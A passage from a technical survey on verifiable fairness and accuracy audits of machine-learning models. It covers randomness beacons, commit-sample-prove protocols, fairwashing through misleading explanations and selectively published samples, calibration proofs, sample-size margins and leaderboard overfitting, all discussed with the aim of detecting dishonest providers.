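If neither side trusts the other to choose the cases, they can use a randomness beacon, a public service that publishes an unpredictable number at regular intervals. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs one that releases 512 random bits a minute. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) notes that users can combine the outputs of several beacons bit by bit, and the result is random if at least one of them is. This requires that no operator can choose its number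 after seeing the others.

*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) presents a protocol called NoCherry. The holder of a private pool of test cases commits to every item and registers the list with several independent servers. A random beacon value published a few seconds later determines which items the holder must reveal, and anyone can check the selection afterwards. Committing to 100,000 items takes a fifth of a second on a laptop.

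NoCherry lets outsiders spot-check the quality of a pool they can't see in full. The same draw could pick the cases for a model audit if the provider commits to its model before the beacon publishes its number. The parties must trust that too few beacon operators collude to predict that number, and that at least one of the required servers is honest about when it received the list.

A dishonest holder could register several versions of the pool and show only the most favourable draw. Suppose 10 of 1,000 items are bad and the beacon selects 100. A single draw misses all the bad items 35 per cent of the time, but a holder with five hidden attempts gets at least one such draw 88 per cent of the time. NoCherry therefore gives each audit a name agreed in advance, and an honest server accepts only one list under that name. The auditor asks the servers afterwards which list they hold, so abandoning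 a bad draw counts as failing.

Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026), in *ZK-SR117*, propose a similar draw from a bank's own records for bank supervision. The bank would commit to the records when it files its mandatory reports. Later, the examiner would sign a beacon value, and the signed value would select the rows for the audit. An examiner who wanted to favour the bank could wait for a convenient value, so Uddin and colleagues would fix the dates in advance. The signature scheme should also allow only one valid signature per message, or the examiner could keep signing until a convenient sample came up. The system is not yet in use, and their experiments used a fixed string in place of the beacon.

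In this design the bank knows every record in the pool. The beacon's random draw stops it from picking favourable rows and makes the sample representative of the pool, but a model fitted to the entire pool would still pass the audit on any sample. To make the test data independent of the model, the bank would have to commit to its model first and then be tested on applications that arrive later. Karamuk and colleagues likewise warn that their protocol can't show that the pool is the right population.

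Couteau and colleagues describe a way to audit a model without collecting records. The parties agree on a public program that generates artificial cases. Its random input is a lottery result or beacon value announced after the model is fixed. Everyone can reproduce the audit set, and the provider's work can be reused for any number of auditors.

The certificate then covers the artificial population, so the parties have to trust whoever wrote the generator. Let $\tau$ be the total variation distance between the artificial and real populations, the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event. An overall rate can be wrong by up to $\tau$. For a group that makes up a share $\beta$ of the artificial cases, the rate within that group can be wrong by up to

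$$\frac{2\tau}{\beta-\tau}.$$

If $\tau$ is 2 per cent and the group makes up a tenth of the cases, that is 50 percentage points, so an error that hardly affects an accuracy audit could make a fairness audit meaningless.

### Several data holders

Hospitals or insurers could each contribute private cases, so that no single organisation knows the whole audit set. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) proposes a similar scheme for AI benchmarks, called PeerBench. Contributors continually renew its secret test sets, and each contributor's reputation determines how much weight its work gets. Karamuk and colleagues plan to use NoCherry in a video benchmark of this kind, where each institution joins by invitation under one accountable identity. They have not yet reported measurements from it.

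How much trust this requires depends on how the auditor combines the scores. Suppose five holders contribute equally and the pass mark is 95 per cent accuracy overall. If one holder leaks its cases and the provider gets them all right, the provider still needs 93.75 per cent on the rest. If four leak, it needs only 75 per cent on the fifth holder's cases. The auditor could instead require 95 per cent on each holder's cases separately. One honest holder with a representative sample would then be enough to catch a bad model, but a hostile holder could also make a good model fail by supplying wrong labels. Each holder would also need enough cases to give a reliable score on its own.

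### Live customers

OATH takes its audit cases from people who apply after the provider has committed to the model, so the provider can't have fitted the model to their applications. The pool consists of actual customers, so nobody has to judge whether it resembles them. The audit instead relies on Franzese and colleagues' assumptions that there is no collusion and that the identity check is reliable.

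These cases also are not the independent draws that the theorem requires, because the mix of applicants changes over time. An audit of last year's customers can establish how the model treated them, but any claim about next year's customers requires assuming that the two groups are alike.

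## Fairwashing and biased samples supplied by model owners

A provider that knows the test cases can build a model to pass them. It can also keep an unfair model and control what the auditor sees. The provider might explain the model through a fairer substitute model, publish a sample of its decisions chosen to look fair, or turn people away on the pretext that the model is unsure about them.

### Explanations fairer than the model

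Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, defined fairwashing as creating a false impression that a model respects ethical values. They studied how explanations of a model can create that impression. For example, a random forest combines many decision trees and is hard to explain directly, so a company may offer a short list of if-then rules that usually gives the same decisions. The explanation's fidelity is the share of decisions on which the rules and the model agree. Many rule lists can have similar fidelity, and a dishonest provider can present one that looks fair.

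On the Adult data, a random forest had a demographic parity gap of 0.13 between men and women among the people who asked for an explanation. One rule list matched 90.8 per cent of the forest's decisions but had a gap of 0.058. On the COMPAS data, the model's gap was 0.17, while a rule list that matched 74.8 per cent of its decisions had a gap of 0.080. A standard inspection tool ranked sex as the second most important feature in the Adult model but the least important in the rule list.

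Explanations for individuals were even easier to falsify. The team looked at 2,634 women whom the Adult model had rejected and whose "neighbourhood" of similar people had a gap above 0.05. For every woman, it found a rule list that gave the same rejection and had no gap. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) later found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that misleading explanations also work for people outside the original group, so testing an explanation on new cases may not expose it.

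An auditor can still look at where the explanation and the model disagree. Suppose a lender approves 60 of 100 applicants in group A and 40 of 100 in group B. Both explanations below match 90 per cent of its decisions:

| | Honest, group A | Honest, group B | Misleading, group A | Misleading, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved applicants whom the rules also approve | 90% | 90% | 83% | 100% |
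| Declined applicants whom the rules approve | 10% | 10% | 0% | 17% |
| Approval rate under the rules | 58% | 42% | 50% | 50% |

The honest rules are wrong equally often in both groups, while the misleading ones hide the gap by erring against group A and in favour of group B.

Even the honest rules show a gap of 0.16 instead of 0.2. If the rules approve a share $T$ of the applicants the model approves and a share $F$ of those it declines, and these shares are the same in both groups, the rules' gap equals the model's gap multiplied by $T-F$, here 0.8. In *Washing The Unwashable* (2022), Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues proved that some understatement of this kind is unavoidable when an imperfect explanation is used in place of an unfair model. An auditor therefore can't treat every difference between the two gaps as fraud.

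The FRAUD-Detect test measures how differently the explanation errs in the two groups and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a threshold. The auditor needs only the decisions that customers received and the ability to query the explanation. In one COMPAS experiment, halving the explanation's gap quadrupled the measured difference.

The threshold matters a lot if the provider knows about the test. For a COMPAS model with a gap of 0.214, an explanation with no gap could pass at a threshold of 0.2. At a threshold of 0.1, the fairest explanation that passed had a gap of 0.107, so the provider could still hide half the gap. A stricter threshold would let the provider hide less but might also flag honest explanations.

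A zero-knowledge proof can let the auditor bypass the explanation. The provider proves the gap in the committed model's own decisions on the same people, which in the example is 0.2 regardless of the gap in the rules' output. A proof that the rules are faithful to the model would be much less useful, because the misleading rules match 90 per cent of its decisions.

A rejected applicant couldn't learn from either proof why the model rejected her. Many rules are consistent with one decision, and a proof can't identify the true reason. Rathi and colleagues' paired test, which changes only the protected attribute, addresses her complaint more directly.

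### Published samples and independent reference data

A provider could instead publish some of its past cases, along with its decisions on them, and invite anyone to calculate the gap. Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2019), in *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling*, concluded that it is very difficult for outsiders to tell when a provider has picked the cases to make itself look fair.

The natural check is to compare the published cases with the population. For a single feature such as income, the auditor can use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. It takes the share of people below each income level in both datasets and finds the largest difference:

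$$\mathrm{KS}=\max_x\left|F_{\text{published}}(x)-F_{\text{reference}}(x)\right|.$$

To compare two datasets on many features at once, the auditor can use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that records in one dataset would have to move to match the other.

Both require a reference sample. Without one, the auditor has only general knowledge, such as the usual spread of ages or postcodes. Fukuchi and colleagues gave their auditor an independent sample from the same population. It included each person's features and group but not the decisions, because the decision rule was secret. With this sample, the auditor could detect crude selection but not careful selection.

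In one simulation, a lender approved about 70 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of the other, using a lower income cut-off for the first. It published 200 of 1,000 cases, chosen so that about 60 per cent of each group were approved. The auditor compared the incomes in this sample with those in 200 reference records, both overall and within each group. The tests flagged the sample about 5 per cent of the time, as often as they would wrongly flag an honest one, even though the auditor knew that only income mattered.

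The samples were too small for the test to detect the distortion. To show 60 per cent in both groups, the lender had to distort each group's income distribution by about 10 percentage points at the cut-off. With 100 people per group in each sample, the test flags only differences above roughly 19 points. The limit falls to 10 points with about 370 people per group in both samples. Enlarging only the reference sample would not be enough, because with 100 published cases per group the limit would stay near 14 points even if the auditor knew the population perfectly.

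Fukuchi and colleagues got similar results on real data. They selected 2,000 of 4,000 COMPAS records and compared them with a reference sample of 1,278 others, then did the same with 2,000 of 20,000 Adult records and a reference sample of 18,842. At suitable approval rates, the selected records were about as close to the reference sample as randomly chosen ones were.

A reference sample that includes trustworthy decisions is far more useful, because the auditor can calculate the gap from it and ignore the provider's selection. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves, within its formal model, that fairwashing is undetectable without an external reference, and proposes adding a second, trusted source of data. That source may be imperfect, but its quality determines how much manipulation the auditor can detect.

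Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, tested a much stronger check, in which a supervisory authority can compare the sample with the provider's full dataset, decisions included. They measured fairness by the disparate impact ratio, the lower group's approval rate divided by the higher group's. Regulators often require at least 0.8. The table shows the highest ratio that a manipulated sample reached without failing any of seven statistical tests:

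| Dataset | True ratio | Sample of 10% | Sample of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Public health coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | no improvement |
| Travel time | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

On four of the seven datasets, the tests kept the ratio well below 0.8. Doubling the sample size helped on all seven, but on three the ratio could still reach the legal threshold. The fraud data were especially easy to manipulate because only about 1 per cent of cases are positive. A sample of 2,000 contains around 20 positive cases, so the ratio can vary widely by chance.

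Using several tests also helped, since a sample that passed one often failed another. Of 10,000 samples that Fukuchi and colleagues' method selected from the Adult dataset, only five passed all seven tests. Lafargue and colleagues' first advice is that the provider should not choose the sample. They also recommend large samples and combined tests. A supervisor with the full dataset can calculate the true ratio directly, so the tests mainly help establish whether the provider misled the auditor.

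A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to publish a sample. The provider commits to its model and its complete records, then proves the fairness gap over all of them. If that takes too much computation, a public randomness beacon can select a sample of the records after the commitment. Either way, the provider cannot pick favourable cases from the committed records. It could still have left people out before committing, a problem that OATH's customer hashes address.

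### P2NIA and synthetic audit data

Auditors may have a good reason to ask the provider for data. Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (*P2NIA*, 2025) trained a model to predict incomes in California, where its gap between men and women was 0.01. When they measured the gap with another state's data, the result was off by 0.13 on average. An auditor using data from any of six states, including Nebraska and Utah, would have reached the wrong verdict.

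In P2NIA, the auditor specifies the number of records and the protected attribute. The provider runs the model on its own data and releases either a noisy copy or synthetic records with similar statistics. Both versions contain people's features, the true outcomes and the model's decisions, so the auditor can calculate the fairness gap without querying the model.

The noisy version uses randomised response. Suppose the provider keeps each yes-or-no decision with probability 0.75 and flips it otherwise. If the true approval rate is 40 per cent, the released data will show about

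$$0.75\times 0.4+0.25\times 0.6=0.45.$$

The auditor knows the flipping probability, so it can work back to 40 per cent, but it can't be sure of any individual's decision. The provider also adds noise to the other columns, including the protected attribute, and the auditor corrects for this in the same way.

On Adult and on US census data, P2NIA's estimates came close to the true gap with modest samples, while an ordinary query-based audit converged to a wrong value. But that audit drew each attribute uniformly from its possible values, which produces many unrealistic people, so an auditor with real census records should do better. The main experiments used a weak privacy setting, under which one person's data could make an output up to about 22,000 times more likely. Stronger privacy made the estimates less accurate.

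P2NIA protects customers' privacy but assumes an honest provider. A dishonest provider could change some decisions before releasing the file. A zero-knowledge proof could show that the decisions came from a committed model and that the noise came from random numbers the provider didn't choose. For synthetic records, the proof would also have to cover how the provider built the generator. The auditor would still have to trust that the underlying records describe the provider's real customers.

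### Black-box audits and private knowledge

Many auditors can only send queries and read the answers. A provider that recognises the auditor can answer its queries more fairly than those of customers. Researchers who studied Facebook's recommendation algorithm with Meta faced criticism when others found that the algorithm had behaved differently during the study than before it.

Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, examined whether an auditor could detect altered answers by knowing what plausible ones look like. They proved that this knowledge doesn't help if it is public, because a provider that knows which answers the auditor would find plausible can always choose some that are both plausible and fair.

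One defence is to give the auditor a private set of cases with correct answers. To hide a gap of 20 percentage points between two equally large groups, a provider must change at least 10 per cent of its answers. Most of a good model's answers are correct, so changing them tends to introduce errors, and the auditor can raise an alarm if the error rate is too high. But the provider can introduce fewer errors by changing borderline decisions, which are the most likely to be wrong anyway.

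The experiments used employment records from Minnesota and photographs of celebrities. Providers could hide fairness gaps of 10 to 20 points, which was the model's entire gap in almost all cases. For smile recognition, the amount they could hide shrank towards zero as the auditor's set grew to 5,000 cases, because good models make few errors on that task and altered answers stand out. On the other tasks, even 5,000 cases left some unfairness undetected.

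Proofs of inference solve this problem more directly, because they show that the auditor and the customers receive answers from the same committed model. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues point out that cryptographic audits such as FairProof need the provider's cooperation and have yet to be adopted.

A provider could still cheat by committing to a single model that behaves differently on inputs that look like audit queries, much as the software in Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests. The auditor's cases must therefore resemble real customers' cases and be unknown to the provider when it commits to the model, as in commit-sample-prove.

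### Feigned uncertainty and proofs of calibration

Some models decline to decide when their confidence is low, which is sensible in medicine or lending. But *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) showed that a provider can train a model to understate its confidence about people the provider wants to avoid. A lender could then discourage these people from borrowing by sending them into a lengthy review, without formally refusing them.

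An accuracy audit would miss artificially low confidence because the model's underlying predictions stay correct. A proof of inference wouldn't help either, since the committed model really does produce the low confidence. The auditor has to check whether the model is right more often than its confidence implies.

A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 70 per cent of the time when its confidence is 70 per cent. To test this, the auditor sorts cases into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The following figures describe a hypothetical lender with 1,000 test cases:

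| Confidence | Cases | Average confidence | Correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 100 | 55% | 79% | 24 points |
| 60–70% | 100 | 65% | 66% | 1 point |
| 70–80% | 200 | 75% | 74% | 1 point |
| 80–90% | 300 | 85% | 86% | 1 point |
| 90–100% | 300 | 95% | 95% | 0 points |

The first bin contains 40 genuinely difficult cases, of which the model gets 22 right, and 60 people about whom it feigns uncertainty, of whom it gets 57 right. The expected calibration error averages the differences, weighted by the number of cases:

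$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\big|=0.03.$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of cases in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. One bin is off by 24 points even though the average is only 3, so Confidential Guardian sets an error limit for every bin.

The provider commits to the model and proves the model's confidence scores on the auditor's reference cases. The proof then assigns each case to a bin and keeps hidden totals of the cases, confidence scores and correct predictions. It checks every bin against the public limit and reveals only whether the model passed.

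Rabanser and colleagues tested the method on several models, each trained to feign uncertainty about a particular group:

| Dataset and target | Share of cases | Accuracy before and after | ECE before and after | Difference in target bin | Proving time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit: younger applicants with low scores seeking home improvement loans | 2.2% | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.009, 0.029 | 11 points | 0.42 s |
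| Adult: married people in professional jobs | 8.4% | 85.0%, 84.9% | 0.011, 0.023 | 9 points | 0.73 s |
| UTKFace: white men's faces | 22.9% | 56.9%, 57.0% | 0.067, 0.173 | 33 points | 333 s |

Accuracy barely changed, while the calibration error at least doubled. A proof for 1,000 cases would take about seven minutes for the credit model but nearly four days for the face model.

The limit can't be too strict, because accuracy in small bins varies by chance. In a bin of 100 cases with 55 per cent confidence, an honest model's accuracy could easily differ from that confidence by 10 points. The differences on the credit and Adult data are about that large, so the auditor would need several hundred cases in the bin to detect them reliably. A provider can also feign less uncertainty, which is harder to detect but separates the targeted people less clearly from everyone else.

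The proof prevents the provider from falsifying the calibration result, but the reference data must include enough of the people the provider targets. In the experiments, detection became much less reliable as the data included fewer of them. The protocol can also use reference cases supplied by the provider, but a dishonest provider could leave those people out. A failed test doesn't prove intent, since an honest provider's model can also be poorly calibrated.

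Calibration also does not guarantee equal treatment. A perfectly calibrated model may still be less accurate and less confident about one group if the lender collected little data on that group. An auditor concerned about this should also limit the difference between the groups' referral rates. Each person sent for review should receive a proof that the committed model's confidence fell below a published cut-off. Otherwise, the lender could claim uncertainty without using the model.

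## A mortgage-lending audit and what a proved score says about the population

Even if nobody has tampered with the model or the sample, a proved fairness gap can differ by chance from the gap among all applicants. ZK-SR117, a bank-supervision design tested on real mortgage applications, gives figures for how large that difference can be.

### What ZK-SR117 proves

Uddin and colleagues used 409,905 American home-loan applications from 2022, taken from the records that lenders file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA). They trained a logistic regression on four features: income, loan amount, debt-to-income ratio, and loan-to-value ratio. They held out 102,477 applications for testing and measured the demographic parity gap between white and nonwhite applicants.

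A fixed sampling procedure, seeded with a nonce (a string used only once), selects the test rows, so anyone with the same nonce and pool gets the same rows. The procedure draws from each group in proportion to its share of the pool, and the nonce determines only which members are drawn. The final sample had 32,768 applicants, of whom 26,602 were white and 6,166 were nonwhite.

Adding up so many decisions in one circuit failed because the running total exceeded the range of numbers the circuit could handle. At 8,192 rows, the result was off by 98 per cent. Adding the decisions in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on, avoided the overflow, but the software couldn't prepare that circuit in a reasonable time. The team therefore split the sample into 32 batches of 1,024 rows. The bank proves four totals for each batch, and the auditor adds them up in the open and calculates the gap.

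Each batch took under 4 seconds to prove, and all 32 took about two minutes. The proofs total 25 megabytes and take less than two seconds to verify. The proved gap was 0.0624, and the gap among all 102,477 test applications was 0.0653, a difference of 0.0029.

Uddin and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether the proof includes the model's own decisions. Their overview describes proving a statistic from aggregate figures, as FairZK does, without running the model on each row. But the circuit they tested does run the model, multiplying each applicant's features by the weights and counting the resulting approvals, so the bank can't make up the decisions. This is practical because the model has only about five parameters.

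Much of the surrounding protocol exists only on paper:

| Part of the design | Status |
|---|---|
| Running the model and counting approvals in batches | tested |
| Calibration error on the same rows | tested |
| Selecting rows with a nonce | tested with a fixed string |
| Nonce from a public beacon, signed by the examiner | proposed |
| Commitment to the pool before the nonce appears | proposed |
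| Proof that the nonce selected these rows | proposed |
| Separate commitment to the weights | proposed |
| Checks for robustness and drift | proposed |

The missing commitment to the weights matters most for an auditor. The software builds the weights into the circuit, so a proof shows only that some model produced the totals. When the team retrained the model, the old version's proof failed against the new version's verification key, as it should. But an examiner has no independent way to confirm that a key belongs to the model the bank uses.

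One batch repeatedly failed because of a single application with an absurd loan-to-value ratio, probably a placeholder code. Uddin and colleagues then capped extreme values by a published rule, and the gap in the full test data fell from 0.091 to 0.065. They attribute the change to that one row, but extreme values in the training data are a more likely cause, because one row in 102,477 can't move an approval rate that far and a test row has no effect on the fitted weights. The choice of cleaning rule changed the gap by 2.6 percentage points, nine times the difference between the sample and the full test data.

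### The margin on an error rate

Suppose a committed model has a true error rate $p$ and the auditor draws $n$ fresh cases. Let $X_i$ be 1 if the model errs on case $i$ and 0 otherwise, so that the measured error rate is the average $\bar X$. For any $s>0$, Markov's inequality limits the chance that the sample understates the error rate by $\gamma$ or more:

$$\Pr[p-\bar X\ge\gamma]\;\le\; e^{-sn\gamma}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{s(p-X_i)}\big]\;\le\; e^{-sn\gamma+ns^2/8}.$$

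The last step uses Hoeffding's lemma, which bounds each factor in the product by $e^{s^2/8}$. The resulting bound is smallest at $s=4\gamma$, where it equals $e^{-2n\gamma^2}$. The same bound applies to overstating the error rate, so the chance of missing by $\gamma$ or more in either direction is at most $2e^{-2n\gamma^2}$.

The pass mark of $t+\gamma$ in commit-sample-prove, where $t$ is the limit on the error rate, is based on this bound, Hoeffding's inequality. Luck and colleagues suggest 10,000 cases for a $\gamma$ of 2 percentage points, or 40,000 for 1 point. Both choices give $2n\gamma^2=8$, so a model with a true error rate above $t+2\gamma$ has at most about a 1 in 1,500 chance of passing.

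That figure is the chance that a bad model passes, which differs from the chance that a passing model is bad. If 1,000 bad models were audited for every good one, up to 40 per cent of those that passed could be bad.

Hoeffding's bound is overcautious when errors are rare, because it holds for every error rate. If a model passes with a measured error rate of 7 per cent or less, one with a true error rate of 9 per cent would have about a 1 in 1,500 chance of passing on only 2,100 cases, by the usual normal approximation.

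### Why a fairness gap needs more data

A gap is the difference between two estimates, and the smaller group determines most of its uncertainty. For approval rates $p_0$ and $p_1$ in groups of $n_0$ and $n_1$ people, the 95 per cent margin is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n_0}+\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}}.$$

With 900 people in one group, 100 in the other and both approval rates near one half, the margin on the gap is 10.3 percentage points. The margin on the overall approval rate for the same 1,000 people would be 3.1 points. Adding a million people to the larger group would only reduce the margin on the gap to 9.8 points. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) therefore measures the data requirement by the minimum number of people from each group instead of the total. Counting by group also helps if a model's owner manipulates the groups' proportions.

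Uddin and colleagues ran into this problem in their first test, which used 64 random rows and gave a gap that was far off. They blamed the error on having drawn only 12 nonwhite applicants by chance. But 12 in 64 is almost exactly the nonwhite share of the pool, so the problem was the size of the sample, not an unlucky draw. With 1,024 rows the error was still 5.5 points. For 32,768 rows they calculated a 95 per cent interval of 0.0545 to 0.0769, or 1.1 points either way. This interval is a better guide to the audit's precision than the 0.29-point error of a single draw.

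Auditing for equal opportunity takes even more data, because only people with a positive outcome count towards a true-positive rate. In a census income example from *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023), the equal opportunity audit needed about 1.6 times as many people as the demographic parity audit.

The decision rule determines who benefits from the uncertainty. Uddin and colleagues would flag a bank only if its measured gap exceeded the limit by more than chance would plausibly explain. They simulated a bank with a true gap of 7 points and a limit of 5:

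| Rows in the audit | Chance of flagging the bank |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 13% |
| 8,192 | 41% |
| 32,768 | 89% |

Under this rule, a bank that breaks the limit benefits from a small audit. A regulator could reverse the burden of proof by passing a model only if the whole margin of error lies below the limit. A bank that meets the limit would then have a reason to supply more data.

### Intersections and many groups

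Combining attributes makes the groups smaller. If half of the 100 people in the smaller group are women, comparing them with 450 women in the larger group has a margin of error of nearly 15 percentage points. Some groups are too small to test at all. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates this limit for each group size. For example, if a model refuses half of all applicants, it will by chance refuse all four members of a group 1 time in 16, so even that result isn't significant at the 5 per cent level.

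Testing many groups also produces false alarms. Twenty independent tests of a fair model at the 5 per cent level have a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) measures unfairness by the largest gap between any two groups, which small samples exaggerate. The simulations in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) divide 1,000 observations among 26 groups, about 38 in each. With groups of that size, a model that approves half of every group in the population would show an average largest gap of about 32 percentage points in the sample.

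An auditor can protect against this by dividing the permitted error probability among the groups. If each of $K$ groups has at least $m$ cases, all the measured approval rates are within $\gamma$ of the true ones except with probability at most $2Ke^{-2m\gamma^2}$. Every measured gap between two groups is then within $2\gamma$ of the true gap. For a $\gamma$ of 2 points and an overall error probability of 1 in 1,000, two groups need about 10,400 cases each and 26 groups need about 13,600 each. The correction adds only about 3,200 cases per group, but the total rises from 21,000 to 353,000 because every group needs its own sample.

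*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) develops bounds that hold for a collection of subgroups at once. An auditor who only wants to know which groups to investigate further can accept some false alarms, and *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) limits the expected share of false flags among the groups flagged.

Small groups also create a privacy problem for ZK-SR117. If a batch contained only one member of a group, the published totals would reveal the model's decision on that person. Publishing only whether the model passed would avoid this, but the circuit would then also have to do the final comparison.

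### Fewer proofs for the same precision

The margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many cases and four times the proving time. Halving ZK-SR117's 1.1-point margin would take about 131,000 rows and eight minutes of proving, which is manageable for a five-parameter model. For an image classifier at VerfCNN's speed, going from 10,000 to 40,000 cases would raise the proving time from 35 hours to nearly six days.

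Stratified sampling, which draws a chosen number from each group, can greatly reduce the sample needed. To estimate the gap within 2 points when approval rates are near one half, an auditor needs about 9,600 people if the sample is split equally between the groups, but 26,700 if it is split nine to one. Singh and colleagues recommend sampling each group in proportion to the standard deviation of its results, which means equal numbers when the standard deviations are similar. ZK-SR117 keeps the groups at their population shares. If the approval decisions vary about equally in both groups, equal numbers would give the same precision with 20 batches instead of 32.

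The auditor can also stop as soon as the answer is clear. But repeating an ordinary significance test after every batch gives chance more opportunities to cause a false alarm. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, solve this by treating the audit as a series of bets against the model. The auditor starts with an imaginary capital of 1, looks at one applicant from each group per round, and multiplies the capital by

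$$1+\lambda\,(Y_A-Y_B-\varepsilon).$$

Here $Y$ is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated gap, and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet, which the auditor fixes before seeing the decisions. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\lambda=0.5$, the capital grows by 47.5 per cent if the model approves only group A's applicant, shrinks by 2.5 per cent if it makes the same decision for both, and shrinks by 52.5 per cent if it approves only group B's.

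If the true gap is within the tolerance, the capital does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40. A second series of bets covers a gap in the other direction, so the total risk of a false alarm is at most 5 per cent, whenever the auditor stops. The expected number of rounds needed to detect a violation grows roughly in proportion to $1/(\Delta-\varepsilon)^2$, where $\Delta$ is the true gap. A model 2 points over the limit therefore takes about 25 times as many rounds to detect as one 10 points over.

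*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) found the same pattern with a related test and a 5-point limit on the gap. When the demographic parity gap was 17 points, the test needed about 200 queries instead of the full 4,000 and was right in all 20 runs. When the gap was 9 points, it needed about 2,400 queries and was inconclusive in a quarter or more of the runs. For equal opportunity gaps of about 8 points, 70 to 80 per cent of runs were inconclusive. Unlike the betting method, this test has no proven limit on false alarms.

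Hiding the weights seems to reduce a fairness auditor's precision only a little. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small networks to estimate the fairness gaps of 1,650 simple classifiers. Giving these networks more queries or more parameters helped more than giving them access to the classifiers' internals. That access mattered much more for detecting answers that a developer had altered, but proofs of inference can detect those alterations without it.

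### Errors that more data cannot repair

All these margins cover only random error. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, note that a model trained on HMDA data reproduces past lending decisions. Suppose 100 creditworthy people from each group applied, and past lenders approved 90 in group A but only 60 in group B. A model that copied those lenders exactly would have perfect accuracy and equal true-positive rates when measured against their records. Its true-positive rates would be 90 and 60 per cent when measured against creditworthiness, and an audit of a million such records would still miss the difference. Demographic parity avoids this problem because it doesn't use the labels.

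Random mistakes in the labels don't average out either. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, independently of the model's own errors, a model with a true error rate of 5 per cent will have a measured error rate of about 14 per cent.

The model may also run differently in use than in the audit. Zhang and Chu ran a language model with 24 billion parameters on the same employment records in 32-bit arithmetic and in a faster 8-bit version. The gap between men and women fell from 5.7 points to 4.2 in the 8-bit version, enough to pass a 5-point limit. In their main tests, verdicts changed only where the limit already lay within the sampling margin, so a narrow pass deserves little confidence.

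An audit set may also represent the wrong people. Uddin and colleagues left out government-backed loans, refinancing and homes that the owner doesn't live in, so their result doesn't cover those applicants. An auditor can sometimes correct a mismatch by weighting the cases. Suppose half of an audit set comes from cities, while 80 per cent of real applicants do. The model approves 60 per cent of group A everywhere, but in group B it approves 60 per cent in cities and 30 per cent elsewhere. The audit would show a gap of 15 points, but the gap among real applicants is 6. Giving each city case a weight of 1.6 and each other case 0.4 corrects this.

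Chugg and colleagues build such weights into their betting test, which makes the audit longer. The auditor has to know the real mix of applicants, or at least how far off an estimate of it could be. Weights also can't make up for people who had no chance of being in the audit set.

Applicants can change after the audit too. The betting test can keep running on new decisions. In an experiment on census data, Chugg and colleagues replaced a fair model with an unfair one at round 400, and the test later detected the unfairness. Commitments and proofs of inference would expose such a replacement immediately, but they would not detect a change in who applies.

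## Leaderboards and repeated audits on one hidden test set

If 100 people answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, the best of them will score about 54 per cent. The scores have a mean of 50 per cent and a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, and the highest of 100 such scores is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. On new questions, the winner would get about half right.

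A provider that submits model after model to the same audit can get an inflated score, because each result the auditor announces reveals a little about the test set. A zero-knowledge proof keeps the weights secret but doesn't prevent this leak.

### Why reuse breaks ordinary confidence intervals

An auditor can easily allow for this kind of luck if all the models existed before the first test. The auditor uses the same Hoeffding bound as for a single audit to limit the error probability of each score, then adds up these probabilities. With 1,000 questions, a margin of 7.3 percentage points covers 1,001 models at once with 95 per cent confidence.

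This calculation fails when a model depends on earlier scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that requires no skill at the task. The attacker submits 1,000 sets of random yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score at least 50 per cent, and answers each question by majority vote among them. On average, these sets match the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines their small advantages. The resulting answers would score about 71 per cent on the test but only 50 per cent on new questions. That gap of about 21 points is almost three times the margin of error for 1,001 models fixed in advance.

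*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) attributes the failure to a loss of independence between the model and the test cases. A confidence interval assumes that nobody used the test cases to build the model, but a developer who has seen earlier scores on those cases may have done so indirectly. This can happen without bad intent, simply because the developer tries several training settings and keeps whichever scores best.

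### Counting the bits of feedback

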